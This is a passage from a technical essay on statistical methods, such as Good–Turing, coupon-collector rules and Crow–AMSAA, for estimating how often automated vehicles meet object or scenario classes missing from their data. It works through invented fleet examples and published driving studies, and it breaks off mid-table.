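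Such forecasts can look precise and still be quite wrong. The invented log's ratio of 0.375 gives a forecast of 37 new classes for 100 times the data, when only four exist. Under the power law, the Dutch data would include all 2,510 arrangements that Celin's grid allows at about 200 times their present size, so the law must stop holding before then. In Eriksson's tests on real data, which included butterflies, a play and messages on a social network, the power-law forecasts were not consistently better than the others, even when forecasting far ahead.

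### A growing fleet

A company can meet more new classes each year even as its novelty rate per mile falls. Suppose a fleet has found 1,000 classes in its first 10 million miles, α is 0.5, and all vehicles share one catalogue. The table compares a fleet that doubles its total mileage every year with one that keeps driving 10 million miles a year.

| Year | Miles driven by the growing fleet | New classes | Miles per new class | New classes for the steady fleet |
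|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 414 | 24,000 | 414 |
| 2 | 20 million | 586 | 34,000 | 318 |
| 3 | 40 million | 828 | 48,000 | 268 |
| 4 | 80 million | 1,172 | 68,000 | 236 |

Under a power law, a fleet that doubles its total mileage each year encounters 2^α times as many new classes as the year before, which is an increase for any α above zero. If α is about 0.5, then compared with the first year, each mile in the fourth year is only about a third as likely to bring a new class, but the fleet encounters nearly three times as many new classes in total. Reliability engineers use the same curve, called Crow–AMSAA, for failures in a system under development.

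The vehicles encounter unfamiliar objects even more often if their catalogue is updated only once a year, because several vehicles can meet the same new class before the update. In this example, there would be about 500 such encounters in the first year and 1,400 in the fourth.

If the number of classes is limited, the increase must eventually end. In Koopman's 100-type world, even a fast-growing fleet would run out of new types after about a billion miles. In the 100,000-type world, growth would mainly bring more surprises for a long time. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, concludes from Koopman's argument that if surprises have a heavy tail, rare events that a test fleet never met will show up once a company puts many more vehicles on the road.

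A type of surprise that occurs once per 100 billion miles would come up about once a century for a fleet that drives a billion miles a year. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that uses 2015 figures. If automated vehicles did all of that driving, they would encounter the same type about 30 times a year. They would also encounter nearly all of the 100,000 types within the first year, with about 3 million surprises in total.

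### How heavy the tail of road objects is

Koopman says in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the tail may be too heavy for developers ever to collect enough of the rare events. He considers the number of edge cases effectively infinite and expects more of them to cause trouble as robotaxi companies add vehicles, miles and cities. (A new city also changes the mix of objects, and some classes do not exist yet, so the missing mass can rise in ways that the formula for fixed roads leaves out.) He thinks developers need to find only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he thinks this could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all.

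Part of his case concerns combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Any reasonable catalogue already includes people, poles and signs, so neither scene would add to a count of object types. A catalogue of 100 classes has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, although most of these need no special response. The distribution of situations could therefore have a much heavier tail than the distribution of objects.

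Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants, people who help a vehicle from a distance when it is unsure what to do. Koopman sees this as an admission that the companies cannot train for everything. The use of assistants suggests that vehicles still meet situations they can't handle alone, but it doesn't show how quickly those situations become rarer with mileage, and Koopman does not measure the tail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls the distribution of driving conditions long-tailed and "potentially even heavy-tailed".

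Published driving data mostly show that unusual scenarios are rare, which is true in both of Koopman's worlds. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of such scenarios, an automated search of 6.4 million miles of driving logs picked out 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, or about 0.03% of the driving. These miles could contain 100 types of scenario or many thousands, and the tail depends on that number. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* reports that even 14 merged datasets held too few rare scenes for its purposes, which also fits both worlds.

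The rare-object counts of Embacher and colleagues come closer to a discovery curve because they show how many classes appear in datasets of different sizes, but they don't give a usable exponent. Lost and Found contains 18 of the 90 classes in 2,239 images, and Mapillary Sign contains all 90 in 105,830. A power law fitted through these two points has an α of 0.42. Replacing Lost and Found with WildDash2, which contains 80 classes in 5,068 images, lowers α to 0.04. The datasets were also recorded in different places with different cameras, and any such curve must flatten because the list stops at 90 classes.

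There is also evidence that the tail matters less than Koopman suggests. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly common things, such as school buses. Koopman would still call these edge cases, because he uses the term for anything with too few examples in the training data, however common it is on the road. But school buses are already in the catalogue, so they don't count towards the missing mass, and trouble with them is no evidence of a heavy tail of unseen classes.

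Many unseen classes may also be harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. If classes were defined by the response they require, and thousands of object types required only 300 responses, K/(en) would limit the expected missing mass to about 0.011% after a million encounters. Defining classes this way would not help a detector that misses an object because of how it looks, and nobody has shown that 300 responses would be enough.

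Celin's counts of traffic arrangements are still the nearest thing to a direct measurement. Singletons were disappearing when arrangements included up to three vehicles around the car, but were still increasing with up to six. None of these works reports equivalent counts for objects. A fleet operator could collect them and divide the number of singletons by the catalogue size after, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million miles on the same roads. The ratio would settle near α if the distribution has a power-law tail, and would eventually fall towards zero if the number of classes is limited.

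## Deciding when enough driving data has been collected

When class frequencies have a heavy tail, a developer will still be finding new classes when time or money runs out, so any stopping rule has to account for unseen classes. Driving researchers have based such rules on the rarest class they want the data to include, on the flattening of the discovery curve, and on the rate of new discoveries. Their published examples all count types of traffic scenario, not types of object.

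### Meeting every class above a chosen frequency

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many stickers a football fan must buy, at random, to complete an album. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses it to decide when to stop collecting data. The analyst adds one imaginary type, with probability p, to the scenario types in the log and scales down the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. A computer draws types at random until every one has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws within which 95% of the runs finish. If the log contains more scenarios than that and no further type has appeared, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete for types with probability p or higher.

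When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, the rule of three gives nearly the same answer as the simulation, about 3/p encounters, where p is the imaginary type's probability. For p = 0.001, the rule gives 3,000, while the simulations gave 2,991 for a highway example with 15 scenario types and 3,001 for one with 45. For a class with a probability of one in a million, the rule gives about 3 million.

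The simulated figure can be much higher if some known types are rare. In a city example with 30 types, 15 had probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the required sample for p = 0.001 rose to 46,007 draws. Nearly all of the extra draws are needed to find known types a second time. A developer who only wants to know whether an unseen type with a probability of 0.001 exists does not need those draws, because the known types are already in the log.

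Three million encounters give a 95% chance of having met any particular class that has a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in each encounter. The chance of having met all such classes can be much lower. If there were 1,000 of them, about 50 would still be missing. There can be at most a million, and a 95% chance of meeting them all would require (ln 20 + ln 1,000,000)/p encounters, or 16.8 million, where p is the probability of each class.

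The 95% is the chance that a class this common would have turned up by now. It is not the probability that no such class exists, although Hauer and colleagues word one of their results that way. Calculating that probability would also require a prior estimate of how likely such classes were to exist.

The rule gives no information about classes rarer than p, which is a bigger limitation for safety. Suppose 100 common classes make up 99% of encounters, and 100,000 rare ones, each with a probability of one in 10 million, make up the other 1%. After 3 million encounters, the log passes the test for p = one in a million. Each rare class still has a 74% chance of being absent, so the missing mass is 0.74%, meaning one encounter in 135 is with a class missing from the log. Celin's 23,412 Dutch scenes would also pass for any arrangement more common than about 1 in 7,800, although the estimated missing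 mass is 0.70%.

If the same 3 million encounters were a fresh sample, collected after the catalogue was fixed, and included no new classes, they would limit the total probability of all missing classes to one in a million. In the main worked example from Hauer and colleagues, the 45 highway types and the 50,000 samples come from the same log, so the example supports only the weaker claim about individual types.

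Hauer and colleagues take p and the confidence level as given, but say suitable values are hard to choose in advance. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenario types that are common in the mountains.

### The effect of finer categories

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* applies the coupon-collector rule to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The team cut the recordings into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles and trained a neural network to sort them into a fixed number of categories. The network produced catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories from the same 9,841 training scenarios.

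| Categories | Samples needed, p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data are therefore sufficient only for the smallest catalogue and the largest p. The team concludes that the number of categories matters, contrary to what Hauer and colleagues found. The results conflict less than this suggests, because Hauer and colleagues found that the number of types made no difference when the imaginary type was the rarest, and the last column of the table is consistent with that finding.

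The jump in the first column probably comes from one or two categories. A category with a single training scenario (a singleton) has an estimated probability of 1 in 9,841. Drawing it again with 95% probability takes about 29,500 samples, close to the 29,986 that the team reports for 128 categories. Drawing two singletons again with the same probability takes about 36,200, close to the figure for 253 categories. If so, the finer categories mainly created singletons, which then determined the sample size. The Good–Turing estimator would use the same singletons to estimate the missing mass.

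Even that estimate would mean little for these data. The network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would count a new scenario as a familiar one. The team also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping each made up about a third. A p of 0.001 is therefore a share of this balanced sample rather than of motorway traffic.

The rule also gives developers a reason to use few categories, because fewer categories need less data. The team warns that using too few would group dissimilar scenarios, but it has no measure for choosing the number. The network's error in reconstructing unseen test scenarios fell from 4.40 to 2.70 as the number of categories increased from 64 to 253, which favours the larger set of categories. The network's accuracy in predicting the next manoeuvre hardly changed.

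### Discovery curves that level off

Many people would judge completeness by plotting the number of classes found against the amount of driving and stopping when the curve levels off. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* shows how much such a curve depends on the classes. All of its driving took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The team ran 100 simulations of five minutes each and cut the recordings into 113,767 segments, each covering one junction or one stretch of road. It then classified the same segments in several ways:

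| Features that define a class | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Road layout, signs and the vehicle's own manoeuvres | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Relation to other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs, manoeuvres and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With the classes in the first row, the curve reached 100% after 12,233 segments and stayed flat for the remaining 101,534 because every class on the list had already been found. The simulated vehicles kept meeting new combinations of roads, traffic and weather, but these appear only under the finer divisions. With all features included, 3,702 of about 5,000 possible classes never occurred.

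A curve can also level off below 100% because the roads contain no more classes to find. The simulations used only three maps, and these had a single junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. The team never saw that sign together with heavy traffic, and more driving on the same maps would be unlikely to change this. Some of the missing classes may not occur on real roads either, so the 26% figure does not necessarily mean the data are poor.

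There is also less evidence than the number of segments suggests. The team analysed each simulation once from every vehicle's viewpoint, so the 1,104 hours of driving come from 8.3 hours of simulated traffic. Each simulation had its own random map, weather and time of day, so for those features the sample is 100 simulations rather than 113,767 segments.

The study is more useful for finding specific gaps. Reviewing all 3,702 missing classes would be difficult, so the team looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five, including overtaking at a red light. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads, which explains many of the missing combinations there. A developer could stage such cases on a test track or in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen.

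A discovery curve contains information about the missing mass if annotators can add new classes. The next encounter adds a class exactly when the object is outside the catalogue, so the curve's expected slope, in new classes per encounter, is the expected missing mass. That slope is hard to judge by eye. Suppose a catalogue holds 1,000 classes after 10 million encounters and the missing mass is one in 100,000. Another million encounters would add at most about ten classes on average, or 1% of the curve's height. Most people would call the curve flat, although a fleet with a million encounters a day would meet an object outside the catalogue about ten times a day.

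The curve slows down early because a few classes account for most of the segments. In the fourth row of the table, 15 of the 175 observed classes account for 85,120 segments, about three quarters of the total. A vehicle meets those classes almost at once, and the curve then depends on the other 160. The team does not report how many classes occurred exactly once, which is needed to estimate the slope at the end of the curve.

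### How much of the recorded driving the categories describe

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure whether a set of scenario categories describes the driving that a developer has already recorded. They also use highD and treat each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. Their ten categories include following a vehicle that brakes and having another vehicle cut in.

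Their time-based measure, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the other moments, either no nearby vehicle fitted any of the scenario descriptions or there was no other vehicle. The actor-based measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A fourth measure also requires the vehicle to play that part for as long as it is nearby.

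For their tag-based measure, De Gelder and colleagues label scenarios with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "rear left lane", which gives 180 pairings of a tag with a scenario category. Each pairing's score is the number of times it occurred divided by a required number, capped at 1, and the measure is the average score. Coverage is 100% when ten examples of each pairing are required. When 100 are required, their counts give about 97%, mainly because certain tags appear in few of the scenarios where the automated vehicle changes lane.

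These measures can reveal categories that the analyst forgot to define. If a quarter of the recorded driving fits no category, the analyst should examine that quarter before estimating what is missing from the recordings. But de Gelder and colleagues point out that a high score can be uninformative. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead raises the time-based measure to 100%, and using only the categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would do the same.

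Some researchers want a coverage measure that can reach 100% in practice, and they criticise an earlier measure, based on distinct sequences of manoeuvres, because nobody knows how many sequences exist. That requirement is reasonable for checking a fixed specification but poor for deciding when to stop looking for unknown classes, because the percentage of classes found can't be calculated without knowing the total.

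### A falling rate of new scenarios

The German Real Driving Validation project estimated how often new scenarios still appear. The project ran from January 2022 to June 2025 and aimed to help manufacturers use real driving data to identify and test critical scenarios faster, according to Yildiz, Kemper and colleagues (2025) in *RDV*. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), the final report by JHP, a reliability consultancy in the project, describes the method. During a measurement campaign, the analyst compares each recorded scenario with a database of earlier ones and notes when each new one appears. JHP treats these discoveries as a Poisson process with a falling rate, meaning that they happen at random but become less frequent as the campaign goes on.

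JHP fits the Crow–AMSAA model from reliability engineering. In its usual form, the expected number of discoveries in t miles is λt^β. Differentiating this gives the rate of new discoveries at that point:

rate = λβt^(β−1).

The constant λ sets the scale, and β sets how the rate changes. If β is 1, the rate stays constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls. For an invented fleet with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.6, the model gives:

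| Miles driven | Classes found | Miles per new class |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 1 million | 398 | 4,200 |
| 10 million | 1,585 | 10,500 |
| 100 million | 6,310 | 26,400 |

Every tenfold increase in mileage divides the rate of new classes per mile by about 2.5. This fleet would have to drive about 880 billion miles for the rate to fall to one new class per million miles. Its catalogue would then hold about 1.5 million classes, so the model would probably have stopped fitting the data long before that point.

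JHP reports that the project fully achieved its goal of developing a practical way to estimate the risk from unknown scenarios. The report contains no fitted values of λ or β, no discovery data, and no rule for deciding when two scenarios are the same. It leaves the full account to an article in the trade magazine *HANSER automotive*. The approach is sensible because it estimates a rate instead of declaring the data complete, but the report contains no evidence of how well the model fits real driving.

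If the vehicles encounter objects at a steady rate and the distribution has a power-law tail, β is the tail exponent α. After T miles and k discoveries, the current discovery rate per mile is βk/T under the fitted Crow–AMSAA model and f1/T under Good–Turing. These estimates are equal when β equals f1/k, the simple estimate of α.

Unlike Good–Turing, Crow–AMSAA uses only the point at which each class first appeared. The usual estimate of β is k divided by the sum of ln(T/t_i), where t_i is the point of discovery i. In the invented log of 20 loose objects, the eight classes first appeared at encounters 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 17 and 20. The logarithms add up to 9.39, so β is 0.85 and the estimated rate of new classes is 0.85 × 8/20, or 34% of encounters. The Good–Turing estimate is 15%, and the true missing mass is 10%.

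Eight discoveries are very few for fitting a curve, but the two estimates differ for a reason that also applies to longer logs. Good–Turing uses the fact that the vehicle met pallets again at encounter 19, whereas Crow–AMSAA leaves out all repeats. Crow–AMSAA also assumes that the whole curve follows one power law. A developer who has kept only the dates of discoveries has to use a model like Crow–AMSAA. A developer with the full log can calculate both estimates, and a large gap between them would be a reason to doubt the power law.

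Using the model to decide how much further to drive is riskier than using it to estimate the present rate. For the invented fleet at 10 million miles, a 95% interval for β would be about 0.57 to 0.63. Over that range, reducing the rate of new classes to a tenth of its present level would take about 210 to 500 times the mileage so far, even if the model were exactly right.

### Stopping on the missing mass

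The road with 100 common and 100,000 rare classes shows how far the rules can disagree about one log. After 3 million encounters, they would give roughly these results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Coupon collector, p = one in a million | Passes at 95% |
| Discovery curve, 100 named classes plus "other" | Flat after about 1,000 encounters |
| Discovery curve, every class named | Still rising, with 74,000 classes unseen |
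| Crow–AMSAA | 0.78% of encounters are with a new class |
| Good–Turing | 0.74% of encounters are with a new class |

The true missing mass, which is the probability that the next object belongs to a class absent from the data, is 0.74%. The coupon-collector rule and the curve with a fixed list would both let the developer stop collecting data, although both are correct about what they measure. A safety rule should instead set a limit on the missing mass.

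The estimate f1/n fluctuates, so a developer who checks it continually and stops as soon as it falls below that limit will tend to stop when it happens to be low. In the invented log, the pallet was the only singleton after encounter 13, so the estimate was 1/13, or 7.7%. Seven encounters later it was 15%. The true missing mass was at least 10% throughout, so a developer with a limit of 8% would have stopped too early, at encounter 13.

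A safer rule uses the estimate only to decide when to begin a final test:

1. Before collecting data, fix the definitions of classes and encounters and choose the highest acceptable missing mass, M.
2. Drive until the Good–Turing estimate is well below M.
3. Fix the catalogue. Choose the size of a fresh sample and how many encounters with new classes it may contain.
4. Stop collecting if the fresh sample stays within that number. Otherwise, add the new classes to the catalogue and plan another test.

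Suppose M is one in 100,000, and a log of 10 million encounters contains 20 singletons (classes seen only once), so the estimated missing mass is two in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the missing mass is below M, the developer needs a fresh sample of 300,000 encounters with no new classes. If the estimate is right, the chance of this is only 55%. Roughly doubling the sample to 630,000 encounters lets the developer allow up to two with new classes and raises the chance of passing to 87%, which makes a repeat test much less likely.

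Repeated tests need stricter limits, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. If the missing mass stayed just above M, three tests at 95% confidence would give about a 14% chance of at least one false pass. One solution is to allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 1.25% in the second and half the previous chance in each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For tests that allow no new classes, the first three samples would need about 369,000, 438,000 and 508,000 encounters.

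## Checking whether fleet data meet the assumptions

The Good–Turing estimator assumes that a fleet's log is a series of independent draws from a mix of objects that will stay the same afterwards, and that the log captures rare objects as reliably as common ones. Fleet data violate these assumptions in several ways, most of which make the estimate too low.

| Problem | Usual effect on the estimate | Test |
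|---|---|---|
| Vehicles pass the same object repeatedly | Too low | Count by place instead of by encounter |
| One event produces several new classes | Less certain than it looks | Resample whole trips |
| Vehicles move to another city | Too low for that city | Hold out whole cities |
| New products appear | Too low for later driving | Hold out later months |
| The vehicle's own detectors trigger the recording | Too low | Have people check a random sample |
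| Curators pick unusual scenes | Too high | Weight each scene by its chance of selection |

Labelling errors also distort the number of singletons, but only a review of the labels will catch them.

### Repeated encounters with the same object

The invented log of 20 loose objects has three singletons: a ladder, a shopping cart and a mattress. Suppose the vehicle repeats its route and passes the same ladder on the next two trips and the same cart on the next one. The log then has 23 encounters but only one singleton, and the estimate falls from 15% (3/20) to about 4% (1/23). The true missing mass is still 10%, because the extra encounters added no new classes to the catalogue.

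Public driving data contain a lot of this repetition. The 1,000 drives in nuScenes cover only about 5 square kilometres, and *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 79% of its validation samples and 86% of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres in six American cities, the figures are 45% and 42%.

The paper also shows that repeated views of a street do little to help a model on other streets. The team trained a model that draws road maps from camera images, then trained it again with four times as many frames from the same drives. The model's score out of 100 rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split, where test and training streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 points on streets outside the training data. The model maps lane markings and kerbs rather than identifying object types, but extra passes along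 a street are likely to be just as poor a source of new classes.

Ecologists deal with repetition by changing the unit they count. Colwell et al. (2012) explain that in many field studies, researchers independently sample traps, nets or plots rather than individual organisms. Chao and Colwell therefore replace singletons with "uniques", species that occur in exactly one sampling unit.

Counting by place would correct the estimate for the repeated route, but counting by trip would not, because the ladder now occurs on three trips and the cart on two. Suppose the developer divides the 40-mile route into 20 stretches of two miles, and the ladder, cart and mattress lie on different stretches. Three of the 20 stretches then contain a class found nowhere else, so an estimated 15% of new stretches will contain a new class if they are similar and the vehicle drives them as often. A company that plans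 to add streets can use this figure. A company that will stay on the same streets needs to know about new objects arriving there, so it should count by week or month.

### Estimators for sequences with memory

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) studies sequences in which each item depends on the one before it. Its simplest example is a "sticky" sequence, which usually repeats the last class and occasionally draws a fresh one. With a million equally common classes and a 5% chance of a fresh draw each time, a log of 1,000 encounters will contain about 51 classes, so the missing mass is above 99.9%. But a class is a singleton only if the encounter after its first appearance is also a fresh draw, which happens about 2.6 times in 1,000 encounters. Good–Turing would therefore estimate the missing mass at about 0.26%.

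The WingIt estimator extends the leave-one-out reasoning behind Good–Turing. For each encounter, it leaves out that encounter and all others fewer than τ places away on either side, where τ is the window size. It then checks whether the encounter's class occurs in the remaining data. With τ = 1, it leaves out no neighbours, and the result is ordinary Good–Turing.

For example, suppose the test vehicle had circled each block twice, so that each of the 20 objects went into the log twice in a row. The log would have 40 encounters and no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. With τ = 2, both ladder encounters count as new, because neither has another ladder outside its window. The two cart encounters and two mattress encounters count as new for the same reason, so the estimate is 6/40, the original 15%. The calculation is quick even for a very long log, because the program needs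 only the first and last position of each class.

The window τ has to be longer than the memory of the sequence, which Pananjady and colleagues measure by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. If τ is somewhat larger than the mixing time, the mean squared error is at most a constant times τ/n, where n is the number of encounters. Their simulations had 1.2 times as many classes as encounters. When half of the steps repeated the previous class, the error of WingIt with τ = 8 shrank as the sequence grew, but the errors of Good–Turing and of WingIt with τ = 4 did not. On independent data, unnecessarily large windows increased the error only slightly, so a window that is too long is safer than one that is too short.

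A developer who doesn't know the mixing time can choose the window from the data. Pananjady and colleagues measure the share of items in the last third of the sequence that belong to classes absent from the first third. They then choose the smallest window for which the estimate from the first third roughly matches that share. They have no proof that this works, but it did well in their simulations, except on short or very sticky sequences. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the theory to a wider range of sequences, including ones that duplicate items at random, provided the memory fades exponentially.

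On a repeated route, the memory can last for weeks. If a sofa stays on the verge for three weeks and the vehicle logs 50 objects a day, the window must cover more than 1,050 encounters. Under the τ/n bound, a log of a million encounters would then be equivalent to roughly 950 independent ones. A boat in a front garden may stay there permanently, in which case no window is long enough and the developer has to count by place.

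### Resampling whole trips

Dependence also widens the margin of error, as in the example of the removal van that raised the estimate to 8/25, or 32%. To find the uncertainty with the van's trip included as the 11th, the analyst counts the encounters on each trip and how many of them were with a class that occurs on no other trip. A computer then draws 11 trips at random, allowing repeats, and divides the total of the second count by the total of the first. It does this thousands of times.

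The results have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Drawing the 25 encounters one by one would give only about 9 points, because that treats the van's five items as independent. The computer should not recount the singletons in each draw, because picking the same trip twice would turn that trip's singletons into repeats and make the estimates far too low.

### Another city

An estimate based on one city's log can be accurate for that city but poor for another, because the log contains no data on how often missing classes appear elsewhere. If classes outside the catalogue make up 0.1% of encounters in a fleet's present cities but 2% in a new city, moving 10% of the driving there raises the overall figure to 0.29%.

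*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) compares Boston and Singapore using nuPlan, a public driving dataset. Its classes are traffic situations rather than types of object. The team took a snapshot of the surroundings every half second and searched each one for nine patterns, such as a vehicle ahead or a nearby pedestrian crossing. They labelled snapshots that matched none of the patterns "unknown".

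| Pattern | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 72,480 | 179,144 |
| Vehicle ahead | 34% | 11% |
| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | 15% | 2.9% |
| On a roundabout | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| Unknown | 1,618 (2.2%) | 5,457 (3.0%) |

The unknown snapshots show that nine patterns do not describe all ordinary driving, but they aren't a count of unseen classes. The published example is a vehicle that appears to be in a parking lot, which is a common situation. A snapshot also counts as unknown if it matches no query, even if the other city has similar snapshots. The unknown snapshots could come from a small number of separate events, because they total only 13 minutes of driving in Boston and 45 minutes in Singapore, and a few long stops in parking lots could account for much of that time.

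Braat and colleagues describe about 120 hours of data for each city, but at two snapshots per second, their snapshot totals amount to about 10 hours for Boston and 25 for Singapore. With so little driving, the difference between 2.2% and 3.0% is weak evidence that Singapore is less predictable.

The other rows show that all nine patterns occur in both cities, so a catalogue of single patterns from either city would include every pattern found in the other. But the frequencies differ between the cities by a factor of three for vehicles ahead and five for crossings. A class that is common in one city can therefore be rare in another, and some would be absent if classes were defined more narrowly.

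Unfamiliar surroundings can also affect a vehicle's planning. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a driving model only on Boston data and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The model's planned paths led to a collision in 0.01% of cases in Boston, but in 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% of cases in the three districts. Unseen object classes may not be the reason for the increase, since traffic in Singapore drives on the left. The differences among the districts suggest that even Singapore is too varied to treat as a single unit for some purposes.

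Comparisons between cities also require the same labelling rules. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* that Waymo's dataset, recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, has no labels for bicycles without riders, whereas nuScenes labels every bicycle. In their comparison, nuScenes also adds separate classes for traffic cones and barriers. An analyst who built a catalogue from Waymo's labels and checked it against nuScenes data from Boston would count parked bicycles, cones and barriers as new, although all three are common in California and Arizona.

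### New products and old models

Some object classes that automated vehicles will meet do not exist yet. Lee and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which became common only recently. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch, 2019) argues that developers can never finish validating an automated vehicle, because the road environment keeps changing after release. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field.

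The size of this problem depends on whether a type counts as new when it is missing from the fleet's catalogue or from the deployed model's training data. A fleet that shares one catalogue can meet each new type for the first time only once, so the number of first encounters cannot exceed the number of new types. But the fleet's vehicles will keep meeting a type the deployed model wasn't trained on until the developer retrains the model.

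Suppose 12 new types appear each year, evenly spaced, and the fleet meets each one 1,000 times a year from then on. If the developer releases a new model every D years, and each release covers everything the fleet has met so far, an average of 12 × D/2 types are missing from the model at any time. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the encounters per year with types the model has not learned:

| Time between releases | First encounters by the fleet, per year | Encounters with types missing from the model, per year |
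|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 500 |
| 3 months | 12 | 1,500 |
| 1 year | 12 | 6,000 |
| 2 years | 12 | 12,000 |

Preparing a release also takes time. If the training data for each model end three months before its release, every figure in the last column rises by 3,000. For a company that already releases monthly, shortening that three-month gap would help far more than releasing more often. New products are usually rare at first, so the real figures would depend on how quickly they spread.

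Even the 12 first encounters can matter, because in a fleet with 100 million encounters a year, they are 12 times a target of one in 100 million. Collecting more data before release would not lower this number.

Seasons cause a similar error, but a longer log can fix it. A catalogue built from January to September will lack Christmas trees on car roofs, however many encounters it contains. To check for both seasonal classes and new types, a developer can plot the share of each month's encounters that involve a class absent from all earlier months. If the roads don't change, that share should fall as the catalogue grows. A peak at the same time every year suggests seasonal classes, and a share that levels off above zero may mean that new types keep appearing. A heavy tail of rare classes can produce a similar plot over a few months, so reviewers should also check whether the new classes are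 recent products.

### Objects that never reach the log

Fleets can't store everything their sensors record, so vehicles often save data only when a trigger occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues list triggers that ISO 21448 gives as examples: an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe state. If a vehicle hit a small metal bracket without detecting it, none of these triggers might occur, and the bracket would then be missing from the saved data.

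New classes are the most likely to go missing in this way. *Safe Perception* (2022) found that a modern laser-based detector can miss prominent objects near the vehicle, and warns that detectors may miss clearly visible objects because the training data did not cover them. If a trigger captures 95% of encounters with familiar classes but only 25% of those with new ones, new classes that make up 1% of all encounters will make up only 0.27% of those logged.

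To measure the capture rate, the developer must also have vehicles save some randomly chosen minutes of driving in full, whether or not the trigger fires. Suppose people watch these recordings and find 40 rare objects, such as ladders and mattresses, and the trigger would have saved 10 of them. The capture rate is then about 25%, so the developer should multiply the number of rare objects in the triggered log by four. With only 40 objects, the 95% interval for that multiplier runs from about 2.4 to 8.

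The amount of footage needed depends on how rare the objects are. At one every 133 miles, as in the invented log, finding 40 would take about 5,300 miles, or 180 hours at 30 miles per hour. At one every 100,000 miles, it would take 4 million miles. A developer can then test the trigger on a substitute, a known class such as ladders, by removing that class from the detector's training data and counting how many ladders the trigger still captures. The developer would need to repeat this with several classes, since ladders may be easier or harder to notice than the objects that are missing.

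Other sensors can do part of the reviewers' work. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites research that uses drones as reference sensors. The monitor in *Safe Perception* applies simple rules to laser data to find objects that the main detector missed. The rules don't depend on training data, but both the monitor and the detector could miss an object that reflects little laser light, so the paper recommends adding other kinds of sensor. Poddey and colleagues warn more generally that a test that shares the design's assumptions can support a false conclusion, which is worse than having no evidence.

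Curated datasets have the opposite bias, because people or software selected the recordings for being unusual. The analyst can correct for this only if each recording had a known chance of selection. For example, software might flag 10,000 of 10 million encounters as unusual. Reviewers check all of those and a random 1% of the rest, about 99,900. They find 50 encounters with classes outside a fixed catalogue among the flagged ones and one in the random sample. Each encounter in the random sample represents 100, so the estimated total is 150, or 15 per million. Ignoring the selection would give 51 out of 109,900, a rate 31 times as high. The corrected estimate is still rough, because two thirds of it comes from a single encounter.

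### Predicting held-out months and cities

The most convincing test checks all these assumptions except complete recording. The developer compiles the catalogue from part of the data, predicts how many encounters in the rest will involve a class missing from the catalogue, and then counts them. Which part the developer holds out determines what the test can detect.

Consider a fleet that has logged 10,000 encounters in each of four cities. In every city, 98% of encounters are with common classes that all four share. The other 2% are with 40 local classes, each found in only that city and each making up 0.05% of its encounters. One developer holds out a random quarter of the encounters, and another holds out one entire city. On average, they would get roughly these results:

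| | Random quarter held out | One city held out |
|---|---|---|
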